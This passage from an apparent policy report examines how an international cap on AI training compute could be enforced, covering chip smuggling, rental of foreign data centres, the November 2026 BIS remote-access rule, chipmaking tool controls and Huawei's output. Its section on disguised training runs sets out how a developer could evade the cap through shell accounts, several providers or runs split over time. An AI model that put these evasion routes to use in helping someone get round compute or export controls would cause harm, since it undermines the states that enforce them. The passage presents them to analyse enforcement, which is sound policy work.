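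Smuggling looks less serious when the aim is to pressure a state into joining. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 480,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2025 alone. Companies later applied to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, which gives a rough idea of what China would buy in an open market. On that basis, smugglers supplied about 14 per cent of Chinese demand, well below the break-even share of one third in the earlier example. But the applications may exceed real demand, and China also has its own chips and legal imports, so the share of demand it actually meets is higher.

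Smaller states might not be easier to pressure into joining the compute cap. Suppose a state would buy 20,000 H100s in an open market. At the price per chip in the 27-server order, Lui's alleged $300 million of sales would equal about 8,500 H100s, or more than 40 per cent of that state's demand. One competent smuggling ring could therefore make it worthwhile for the state to stay outside the cap. Such a state would probably have fewer dealers and contacts than China, but it would also need far fewer chips.

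Smuggling also grows with the market. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If smugglers keep taking the same share, the computing power they deliver will grow at the same rate, while a fixed cap will not change. Epoch AI's median estimates of smuggled compute tripled between 2024 and 2025, slightly outpacing the market, although new restrictions on legal sales probably explain some of the increase.

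### Why smuggling pays

Restricted chips resell in China for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Epoch AI lists one broker whose order of roughly 2,000 chips was worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and $103 million on resale. If the broker gains that $53 million on three orders out of four, the loss on the fourth has to exceed $159 million to make the business unprofitable on average. CNAS thinks that several of the 2024 cases could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million, so the fines look high enough in theory to make smuggling unprofitable at those odds.

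Financial penalties deter smugglers less in practice. Epoch AI's assumed detection rate of one in four includes schemes that only journalists uncovered, so the chance of punishment may be lower. If the authorities punish one scheme in ten, the loss would have to exceed $477 million to deter smuggling, which is more than a shell company can pay. Prison is a better deterrent, and conspiracy to break American export law can bring up to 20 years in prison. But it only deters people whom the authorities can arrest. One of the three defendants in the Super Micro case was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges, and Chinese dealers break no Chinese law by selling restricted chips.

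A government that rejected a compute cap and wanted AI chips would welcome smuggled shipments, so the cap's members would have to stop them before they arrived. When rich countries phased out CFCs, by contrast, smugglers had to deceive customs officers in both the exporting and importing countries.

Tighter denial can also make smuggling more profitable. The United States blocked sales of the H20 between April and July 2025, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in that period. Epoch AI converts this to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Blocking the H20 still reduced China's supply if it removed more computing power than smugglers added, but smuggling may increase when members close a legal channel.

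### Better inspections and more money for enforcement

Cheap changes to inspections could have made several of these schemes harder. Inspectors could switch servers on, work for someone other than the sales department, and ask to see the data centre's electricity contract before the first delivery. Nvidia and Super Micro would lose some sales and make others later, but the changes need no new technology.

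BIS has lacked the money for more thorough checks. CNAS calculates that the agency spent about $55 million a year on export enforcement, while the smugglers in three reported cases probably made $140 million. The enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even though the agency had taken on the new chip rules and the controls that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CNAS urged Congress to grant the White House's request to raise the whole BIS budget from $191 million to $313 million for 2026. The increase of $122 million would be small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers in one alleged scheme, but extra inspectors would achieve little if they only checked the labels on servers.

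Paying informants may be a better use of the first few million dollars. Smuggling a server the size of a refrigerator takes drivers, warehouse workers and clerks, any of whom could report it. CNAS proposes a reward programme modelled on that of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC pays informants between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties they help to collect, and those penalties have come to at least $7 billion since 2011. At those rates, a warehouse worker whose report led to a $200 million fine would receive at least $20 million. Rewards would work less well where the worker lives in a country that protects the smugglers.

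### Registries and location checks

CNAS also suggests that BIS use its existing powers to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or sells a controlled chip. This would achieve much of what Belfield wants from a registry and a chain of custody. In the Texas case, officials could have seen a large purchase by a company without a data centre. The registry would have helped less with the Super Micro servers, because it would have listed them at the buyer's warehouse, which held dummies with the right serial numbers. Inspectors need to read an identifier from the chip itself, because a hair dryer can remove a serial number label.

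A registry also depends on the countries that chips pass through. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that the United States had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia's trade statistics for 2024 and 2025 still recorded only a sixth of the server imports that China attributed to Malaysia. Comparing the two countries' records revealed this gap with little effort, but it worked because China published its import data, and a state trying to hide a forbidden training run could stop publishing its own.

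Location verification would check the chips directly. CNAS favours software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and BIS could require regular proof from owners who want to import more chips. Dummy servers could not pass the cryptographic challenge described earlier. Investigators would also learn which chips had moved and who had last bought them.

How much chip reporting would help enforce a compute cap depends on how often the chips have to report. If Epoch AI's estimate for the whole case is scaled by value, the $510 million of servers diverted in spring 2025 held about 29,000 H100-equivalents. They would need 40 days to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, so a monthly check would detect the diversion in time. But they would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in four days and 10²⁴ in less than ten hours, long before the next monthly report was due. The actual audit came in August, which left enough time for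 at least one complete run at 10²⁶ FLOP and possibly two.

A location check can reveal that chips may have been smuggled, but it cannot recover them. Unless members could disable the chips remotely, they could only punish the seller and refuse the next order. An unresponsive chip may simply be broken or switched off, so officials would have to decide how many unresponsive chips to tolerate. If 1 per cent of a million H100s were unresponsive at any time for innocent reasons, a thief could hide 116 stolen chips among those 10,000 without much risk, but 100,000 stolen chips would be conspicuous. Location checks therefore suit a high cap much better than a low one, and they do nothing about chips already smuggled that lack the feature.

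Congress may require companies to do more than they have been willing to do. The Chip Security Act, which would add controls on chip exports, has support from both parties, according to The Korea Times. A legal requirement would apply to every chipmaker, whereas a company that tracked its products voluntarily might lose customers to a competitor that did not.

### The November 2026 licensing rule

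BIS changed the rules for the transit countries in November 2026, and exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to several countries in Southeast Asia, GZERO Media reports. The route that Lui allegedly used in 2023 and 2024 required no American approval until the servers left Malaysia or Singapore. The new rule lets officials examine the buyer before the chips leave the manufacturer, while they can still block the shipment.

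Officials will see much the same paperwork that misled the manufacturers, so the rule is useful only if they check that paperwork. They could compare an order with the electricity available to the buyer, find out who is paying, and refuse companies with no history in the business. Hao Global did not need a licence because it bought its chips inside the United States, where the November rule does not apply. If it had needed one, a licence officer who spent a day on each large order would probably have stopped it.

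Smugglers can also change their routes. C4ADS had already traced diverted shipments through India, which is outside Southeast Asia. Members of a compute cap could require a licence everywhere, as the abandoned Diffusion framework did, to avoid chasing smugglers from one country to the next. They would then have to process every large order in the world.

Nvidia went further than the rule required. According to GZERO Media, it told the companies that build servers around its chips to stop sending them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* reports that the new American restrictions, which also cover remote access, have largely cut Chinese developers off from newer and more powerful chips. This evidence was gathered within weeks of the change, and smugglers have had little time to adapt.

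The halt shows how quickly one dominant supplier can close a route when it chooses to. It also penalises honest data centres in four countries for what some of their neighbours may have done. A coalition would most want to recruit intermediary countries like these, but their governments have less to gain from joining if companies that obey the rules still lose their chip supply. A coalition could reduce this effect by resuming supply first to data centres that admit independent inspectors and allow their chips to transmit their location.

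## Renting chips in other countries

A developer in China can train a model on chips it rents in a Malaysian data centre. It opens an account, uploads its code and training data over the internet, starts the run, and downloads the finished model's weights, which fit on a few hard drives. The chips never leave Malaysia, so customs officers have nothing to intercept, and a location check would show the chips where they are supposed to be.

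A customer that rents chips never builds up a stock of them, and the provider can close its account within minutes. But the customer keeps any model it has already trained, so closing the account after a forbidden training run achieves very little.

### American law before November 2026

Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that cloud companies worked for almost twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power was not an export. According to WilmerHale, BIS had advised that a provider ships no goods, software or technology to the customer.

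In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence for advanced chips sent to any country "for an entity" headquartered in China. A Chinese company that bought chips for its Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence. BIS did not explain whether a Malaysian company needed one to buy chips and rent them to Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that, as a result, Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them abroad.

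The May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion framework created doubt about whether even purchases by Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed a licence. BIS settled the matter a year later. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to these subsidiaries everywhere, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, and it was unclear how many had shipped in the meantime.

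BIS had already shown that it could control remote use by attaching conditions to a sale. Its January 2026 rule on H200s required Chinese importers to vet their customers and keep blacklisted organisations from using the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China*, 2026). Exporters also had to give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places (PolicyRisk, *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*). For most of 2026, a data centre in China with H200s therefore faced stricter rules about its remote users than one in Malaysia with faster Blackwells.

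### Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia

The size of the rental trade is poorly documented. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated on ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years. That was roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed much of the Malaysian capacity to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and thought Oracle and other American companies were probably building some of the rest for ByteDance and similar customers.

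If each H100 needs one kilowatt, three gigawatts would power about three million H100s, and 4 per cent of those could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in 100 days. But Patel was estimating capacity, and much of it may have been unfinished or used for other equipment. ByteDance's rentals appear to have been legal under the law as BIS had explained it at the time.

The best-known accusation concerns Thailand. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the Chinese company Moonshot AI "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand". He thought Moonshot had probably used these Nvidia Blackwell chips to train its models. A week earlier, Moonshot's Kimi K3 had alarmed American competitors, and Kratsios also accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot and Nvidia did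 not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The Thai outlet MGR Online reported that month that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had told American officials to drop their prejudice and stop smearing China's achievements.

Kratsios said Moonshot had broken American export rules, but the two verbs he used, "acquire" and "access", describe different acts. Acquiring the servers without a licence would have broken the 2023 rule wherever they were located, but BIS had not prohibited accessing servers that belonged to somebody else. Kratsios published no evidence and did not say how many chips were involved. Even seven racks of 72 chips would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, at the earlier ratio of 2.5 H100s to one of these chips.

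Moonshot had agreed to pay $150 million to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and dropped the deal in the week that BIS announced its new rule, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for the computing power of one H100, $150 million buys 50 million hours, or 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The deal could therefore have paid for a run above three of the four caps considered earlier.

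Nvidia had tried a limit of its own shortly before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access* reports that Nvidia told data-centre operators to get 51 per cent of their business from non-Chinese companies. A percentage limit is a poor safeguard against a large training run, because an operator with 100,000 H100s could still have rented 49,000 of them to a single Chinese developer. That developer would have needed 24 days to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

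### The November 2026 rule

The BIS rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, took effect on 19 November 2026. It guards against remote use of advanced chips by companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

| Control | What requires a licence | What it leaves out |
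|---|---|---|
| The 2023 rule, as BIS now interprets it | Chips for a data centre in which a covered company uses more than half the computing power | Customers that use less than half |
| New data-centre rule | Chips for any foreign data centre that gives covered companies access to more than 12 million points of total processing performance | Smaller rentals, and data centres inside the United States |
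| New country rule | Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | Recipients with American headquarters, if the supplier reports monthly |

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the list of countries, with an exemption for approved companies. The National Law Review converts 12 million points into 758 H100s, less than half the yearly exemption for small orders under the Diffusion framework.

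Before Nvidia or a server builder ships to a foreign data centre, it must find out how the data centre checks its clients and whether anyone in a covered country owns or controls those clients, even indirectly. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a customer from outside the covered countries that trains a model for a Chinese company.

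After receiving the chips, a data centre needs a licence if it starts renting more than the threshold to covered companies, because BIS treats the change as a new transfer even if no chips move. Operators that were already renting above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule restricts rental without banning it.

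The rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States, because those chips have not been exported. It also lets data centres serve covered companies without a licence if the chips run only "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that users see. The exporter must report the arrangement to BIS, but someone still has to check that the chips do nothing else.

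BIS also maintains that its 2023 rule always covered a data centre's main remote customer, and has invited companies that broke it to come forward. This position is surprising because cloud companies had relied on BIS's advice for years. WilmerHale doubts that existing law authorizes every part of the new rule, partly because BIS had asked Congress for a law on remote access.

That law is the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, and a bipartisan group of four senators sponsored a Senate version. The bill would let BIS license remote access and punish violations without having to identify an export. It had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* reported that some lawmakers wanted to put provisions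 from this and three related bills into the annual defence package.

### Finding a disguised training run

The American threshold limits how much computing power a customer can use at one time, whereas a compute cap limits the total that goes into one model. A provider enforcing a cap would therefore also have to track how long each customer used its chips. With 757 H100s, one fewer than the threshold, a customer would exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days and 10²⁵ in five months.

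Suppose a developer in a country outside the agreement wants to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. It needs 12,000 H100s for 97 days, so it opens accounts with one provider under the names of twenty companies, and each company rents 600 chips.

The provider would start by checking each customer's identity. It can look up the company's owners, ask what the company does, and trace who pays the bill. A new company that spends more than $4 million over the whole rental period on 600 H100s, at $3 per chip per hour, ought to have staff and a product. These checks catch careless customers but are less effective against a real company that agrees to act for someone else.

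Next, the provider would add up the chip use of related accounts. Twenty companies may share a bank, a director, or engineers who log in from the same addresses. Their connection is hardest to disguise on the provider's own network, because chips that train one model together have to exchange results constantly. Heavy traffic between the machines of twenty supposedly unrelated companies would reveal the connection.

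A provider's electricity and network records can show what the chips are doing without the provider reading the customer's data. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks, with regular bursts of communication and pauses to save a copy of the model. Chips that answer users' questions work in small groups, and their load rises and falls with the time of day. These patterns are less distinct in later stages of training, when a model generates and grades many answers, because this looks more like serving users.

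A provider would have to study a customer this closely only if the customer's related accounts added up to about 5,800 H100s or more. Fewer chips could not exceed 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, even at full utilisation. With a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, the number falls to 58, and the provider would also have to study many universities and start-ups.

These methods fail if the developer spreads its accounts over twenty providers. Each provider sees only one medium-sized customer, and the traffic that would have linked the accounts now leaves the data centre. The BIS rule counts "linked data centers" together, but a provider may not know that a customer has linked the provider's data centre to a competitor's. The table shows how many separate data centres a developer would need to stay below the American threshold in each one.

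| Cap (FLOP) | H100s for 100 days | Rental bill at $3 an hour | Data centres needed, with at most 757 H100s in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 116 | $0.84 million | 1 |
| 10²⁵ | 1,160 | $8.4 million | 2 |
| 10²⁶ | 11,600 | $84 million | 16 |
| 10²⁷ | 116,000 | $840 million | 154 |

Splitting a training run across distant sites can waste computing power. Connections between the sites are much slower than those inside a data centre, so developers have to let each site work alone for a while before combining the results. They can avoid this waste by splitting the run over time instead, training at one provider for a month, saving the model, and continuing at the next. No provider would then see a total above the cap, even though the model's total training exceeded it.

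Member states could respond by requiring every provider to report each customer's ultimate owner and hours of use to a shared register. An agency could then add up a customer's rentals across providers, which no single provider can do. This would work fairly well at 10²⁷ FLOP, because few customers spend hundreds of millions of dollars and it is hard to maintain a false identity at 154 data centres. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could rent a dozen H100s from each of ten providers through ten subsidiaries, and each bill would look like that of a small research group. The agency could add up these rentals only if it knew that the subsidiaries had the same owner.

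### Banning rental or supervising it

Members of a compute cap could forbid their data centres from serving customers from non-parties. Or they could let non-parties rent chips that inspectors supervise, which is the default in the draft by Scher and colleagues.

To enforce a ban, a provider has to know who its customers are, whereas enforcing the cap on supervised chips mainly requires knowing what they are running. Members would need to monitor runs anyway, because their own developers must obey the cap too. A non-party can get around a ban by posing as a Malaysian company, but it still can't exceed the cap if inspectors stop every run that approaches the limit. Identity still matters when a customer splits its run. Monthly reviews of records would be far too slow for a low cap, so metering would have to be continuous and the data centre would have to stop the job automatically.

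If members want to pressure a state into joining, a ban is a more natural choice than supervised rental. In the earlier example, membership was worth 5 to a state and open chip supply was worth 15. If supervised rental gave an outsider 40 per cent of that value, it would get 6 and stay out. Members could ration the rentals or charge for them. A fee that took half the benefit would leave the outsider with 3, so it would again be better off joining.

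Supervised rental also creates a threat that hardware sales do not, because a state that runs its banks and hospitals on rented chips would suffer as soon as the provider closed its accounts. A government that foresaw this would limit how much it rented, much as China discouraged purchases of the H20.

Supervising rentals is better for prevention than banning them when a state has few chips of its own. The state's companies could do permitted work where inspectors can see it, so they would have less reason to buy from smugglers. A ban would push some of that demand towards hardware that nobody monitors.

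The argument is weaker when a state already owns many chips, because renting can free them for other work. Suppose a state has 116,000 H100s, all busy with ordinary services. If it moves those services to rented chips in Malaysia, it can use its own for a 100-day run at 10²⁷ FLOP, and inspectors in Malaysia will see only ordinary services such as online shops and chatbots. Under a ban, the government would have to shut the services down first. A determined government might do so, but the disruption would do it some harm and might alert other states. Members could reduce this risk by renting only to states that declare their own chips and admit inspectors, though a state willing to accept those terms would already be meeting much of what joining requires.

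Host states lose the most under a ban. If Patel was right about who was behind Malaysia's construction boom, a ban would leave the country with data centres built largely for customers it could no longer serve. Other customers might rent some of the space during a chip shortage, but probably at lower prices.

Under supervision, hosts would have to admit inspectors and share commercial records. They would keep their customers, except for some who would leave for countries with less oversight. Malaysia has already moved in this direction. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

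Host countries have reason to suspect that the American rule serves more than security. In the five listed countries, a local company needs a licence for its chips but an American cloud company operating there does not, and Chinese customers turned away from Malaysia may still rent in the United States. The Commerce Department has also warned that it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, a penalty similar to the kind Nordhaus favours. A coalition that wanted host countries to cooperate willingly could apply the same checks to data centres in every member state and give the hosts a share of any fees it charged outsiders for supervised rental.

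## Chipmaking tools and Chinese production

To limit the compute of a state that makes its own chips, as China does, suppliers also have to withhold the machines, parts and memory that its factories need.

Withholding chipmaking tools takes longer to have an effect than withholding chips. A cancelled chip shipment affects the buyer at once, whereas a ban on lithography machines leaves existing factories running and hinders only new ones. Members of a compute cap would therefore have to start withholding tools years before they needed the result. But the effect also lasts longer, because a smuggler can replace a missing chip within weeks, while nobody outside ASML has built a working EUV machine for chip production.

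### Printing fine patterns without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer lines. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the best DUV machines use 193 nanometres. These DUV machines put a thin layer of water over the wafer to sharpen the image, so engineers call them immersion machines.

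A factory without EUV can still use multipatterning to make patterns finer than one DUV exposure allows. It splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones, prints the first, and then prints the others in the gaps. Each extra exposure takes machine time and must line up with the previous ones to within a few nanometres, so multipatterning reduces output and increases defects.

SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses multipatterning to make 7-nanometre processors, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade.

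Defects do the most damage to large chips, because one flaw can ruin the whole piece of silicon, or die. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a yield (the share of dies that work) of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, 800-square-millimetre dies would have a yield of only 12 per cent. Huawei appears to have switched to smaller dies to reduce this problem. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and its successor, the 950, has two of about 400. At the same defect rate, that change would raise the yield from 18 per cent to 35 per cent.

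Low yields make chips expensive, but a government that wants one forbidden training run can afford a lot of waste. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At a yield of 35 per cent, about 50 of them work, enough for 25 Ascend 950s, each with half the computing power of an H100. A 100-day run at 10²⁶ FLOP needs 11,600 H100s, or the Ascends from about 930 wafers. If we assume that every wafer passes through an immersion machine 50 times, a single machine processing 330 wafers an hour, the speed of ASML's current flagship, could complete those passes in six days. A real factory would be slower, and the chips would also need memory, but China has far more than one immersion machine, so a ban on further sales could not keep it below a cap of 10²⁶.

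### Why the suppliers did not move together

The United States restricted chipmaking tools in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan followed in 2023, with narrower rules.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main tool controls on China | From October 2022 | Licence requirement issued in June 2023; no EUV machine ever shipped | Licence requirement for 23 types of tool, announced in 2023 |
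| Servicing of tools in advanced Chinese factories | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Power to blacklist a chip company | Yes | Only through sanctions | Only for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
| Power over goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No | No |

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains how American and allied export control powers differ. BIS can blacklist a company, restrict an ordinary good because of its intended use, and forbid Americans to help a Chinese factory. Under its Foreign Direct Product Rule, it can also claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology. Allied export laws mostly grew out of agreements against weapons of mass destruction and are much narrower.

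Those agreements are also slow. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, requires consensus among members that include Russia. Adding an item to its lists can take up to three years, and its founding document rules out controls directed against a particular state. When the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking tools in 2023, they had to do so outside the arrangement, under their own laws.

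The Netherlands and Japan could both have acted sooner, because the Dutch government based its 2023 rule on a 2021 EU regulation and Japan used a 1949 statute. CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement capacity mattered as well as the law. Acting risked retaliation, which China had threatened. In March 2022 its ambassador to the Netherlands said that closer alignment with the United States would have consequences and that "China won't just swallow this".

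Chinese companies used the delay to buy equipment. They spent a record $49.5 billion in 2024, when China accounted for 41 per cent of ASML's system sales, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that they have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but gives no source for the estimate. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) explains that a company can also buy a machine for a factory that makes older chips and later move it to an advanced one.

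Servicing is another gap. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research are barred from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are allowed to, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. A ban on servicing would work much faster than a ban on new machines. IO+ says, again without a source, that yields start to degrade after 12 to 18 months without servicing. Chinese factories have prepared for this by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, and they will be better prepared the longer suppliers threaten to stop servicing without doing so.

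The export controls also do not cover some tools that China may need next. Huawei plans to stack one processor die on top of another, which would fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Epoch AI finds that most of the machines for joining the dies are not controlled. Besi, a leading maker of one type, earned 45 per cent of its revenue in China by the end of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. Huawei does not expect to stack dies in an AI chip until 2030, so suppliers have time to restrict these machines if they can agree to do so.

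### The MATCH Act and Pax Silica

In early December 2026, Congress was considering including the MATCH Act, a bill on chipmaking tools, in the annual defence package. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the bill in April. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, it would ban DUV exports to all of China, restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would extend the Foreign Direct Product Rule to their companies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would also direct officials to seek bans by allies on servicing at the factories it covers.

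The sponsors have a commercial motive as well as a security one. Senator Pete Ricketts complained that American tool restrictions are stricter than those of allies and put "American companies last", according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. Tokyo Electron can keep customers that Lam Research has to turn away, which is the free-rider problem among suppliers described earlier.

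The Dutch government rejected the bill in November. Quell (2026) reports in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China* that the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". Sjoerdsma warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all. The company expects revenue of €43 billion to €45 billion in 2026, and China accounts for a fifth of its system sales, so several billion euros a year are at stake. China also called the bill and two related ones a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow (2026) in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

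The threat might still work, because ASML depends on American parts and technology. But it would give ASML a reason to replace them, and a government that complies under pressure may enforce the rules weakly. For a compute cap, Barrett's minimum participation clause looks like a better way to get the same result, since each supplier would agree to stop only if the others did.

Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025, is the closest thing to a chip suppliers' coalition. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) describes the Pax Silica declaration as a framework for strengthening supply chains and coordinating economic-security efforts. The first signatories were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose companies are the hardest to replace, were not among them. By August 2026 the declaration had 25 signatories,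 including the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June.

Pax Silica is far from a denial agreement. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, files it under export licensing, but ITIF lists its aims as reducing dependence on vulnerable suppliers, expanding trusted production and encouraging investment. Five months after the Commission signed, the Dutch government was still publicly opposing Washington over DUV machines. The group could be useful for negotiating a common control list, but a supplier would need firmer promises from the others before it gave up a large market.

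### Taiwanese dies and stockpiled memory

Huawei obtained some of its most important components abroad. In 2024 it bought about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI calls a shell company. TSMC could not legally make the chips for Huawei, but it could take an order from a customer it believed to be independent. A later teardown of an Ascend 910C revealed TSMC dies next to memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

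Half a billion dollars bought a great deal of computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that Huawei made about 610,000 910Cs in 2025, many of them with TSMC dies. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs 60 per cent as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Even if only half the 910Cs contained TSMC dies, those chips would match about 183,000 H100s, more than enough for a 100-day run at 10²⁷ FLOP. Smuggling that many finished H100s would have meant diverting about $5.7 billion of hardware.

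In January 2025 BIS responded with its Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A foundry must now presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless its designer is approved, or a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirms that it has too few transistors to be one. The rule would probably have exposed Sophgo's order, because the dies were unusually large and Sophgo would have had to prove what they were for. It is also harder to evade than a blacklist, because it does not depend on discovering who is behind a customer.

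Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in the last few months of 2024, before the American controls on it took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they bought about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. A 910C uses 128 gigabytes, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips before losses in production. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

The stockpile kept Huawei's production going for about two years. Members of a compute cap could prevent a repeat by making controls effective on the day they announce them, but a negotiation between several governments is hard to keep secret. They could instead limit sales to each country's usual level as soon as talks began.

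### Chinese output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output will be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the extremes of the estimates. Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, ahead of companies such as Cambricon.

The table divides Huawei's output by type of memory. Epoch AI gives the number of chips in each row and the total in H100-equivalents. The H100-equivalents for each row follow from its statement that a 950 has roughly half the computing power of an H100. The last column assumes 50 per cent utilisation, and 16-bit arithmetic for the 910C because that chip does not natively support 8-bit arithmetic.

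| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100-equivalents | 100-day runs at 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | A slower type than HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 | 33 |
| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 | 15 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 10 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 3 |

The last column is optimistic. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which needs little memory bandwidth, so it would be a poor chip for training, which needs more. Huawei's software is also far less mature than Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

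Huawei's 950DT chips could be used to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP even with bad software, provided the run could be completed at all. At 10 per cent utilisation, a 100-day run would need 116,000 of them, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000. Of these, the 240,000 with Chinese memory are in some doubt. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*, from late November, says that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make HBM in volume, and that the best HBM from CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, is reportedly still in an early trial run. If none of those 240,000 chips were made, the other 80,000 would need 145 days.

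A developer also has to connect the chips in one place. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world. That is enough for a 100-day run at 10²⁶ if Colossus 2 has at least 166,000 H100-equivalents, which is very likely because xAI, which built it, had roughly 660,000 in total by the end of 2025.

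Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but its total output in 2026 amounts to 11,600 H100-equivalents every five days. If it had only Chinese HBM, producing that many would take five weeks, according to Epoch AI's figures.

With a cap of 10²⁷, by contrast, Huawei's whole output for 2026 would be just enough for one 100-day run at the cap, at 50 per cent utilisation, if it had no foreign HBM and did not use slower memory. Denying HBM could therefore have constrained China for a year or two if China had started with no other chips, but it already had around two million H100-equivalents.

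### Chinese lithography machines

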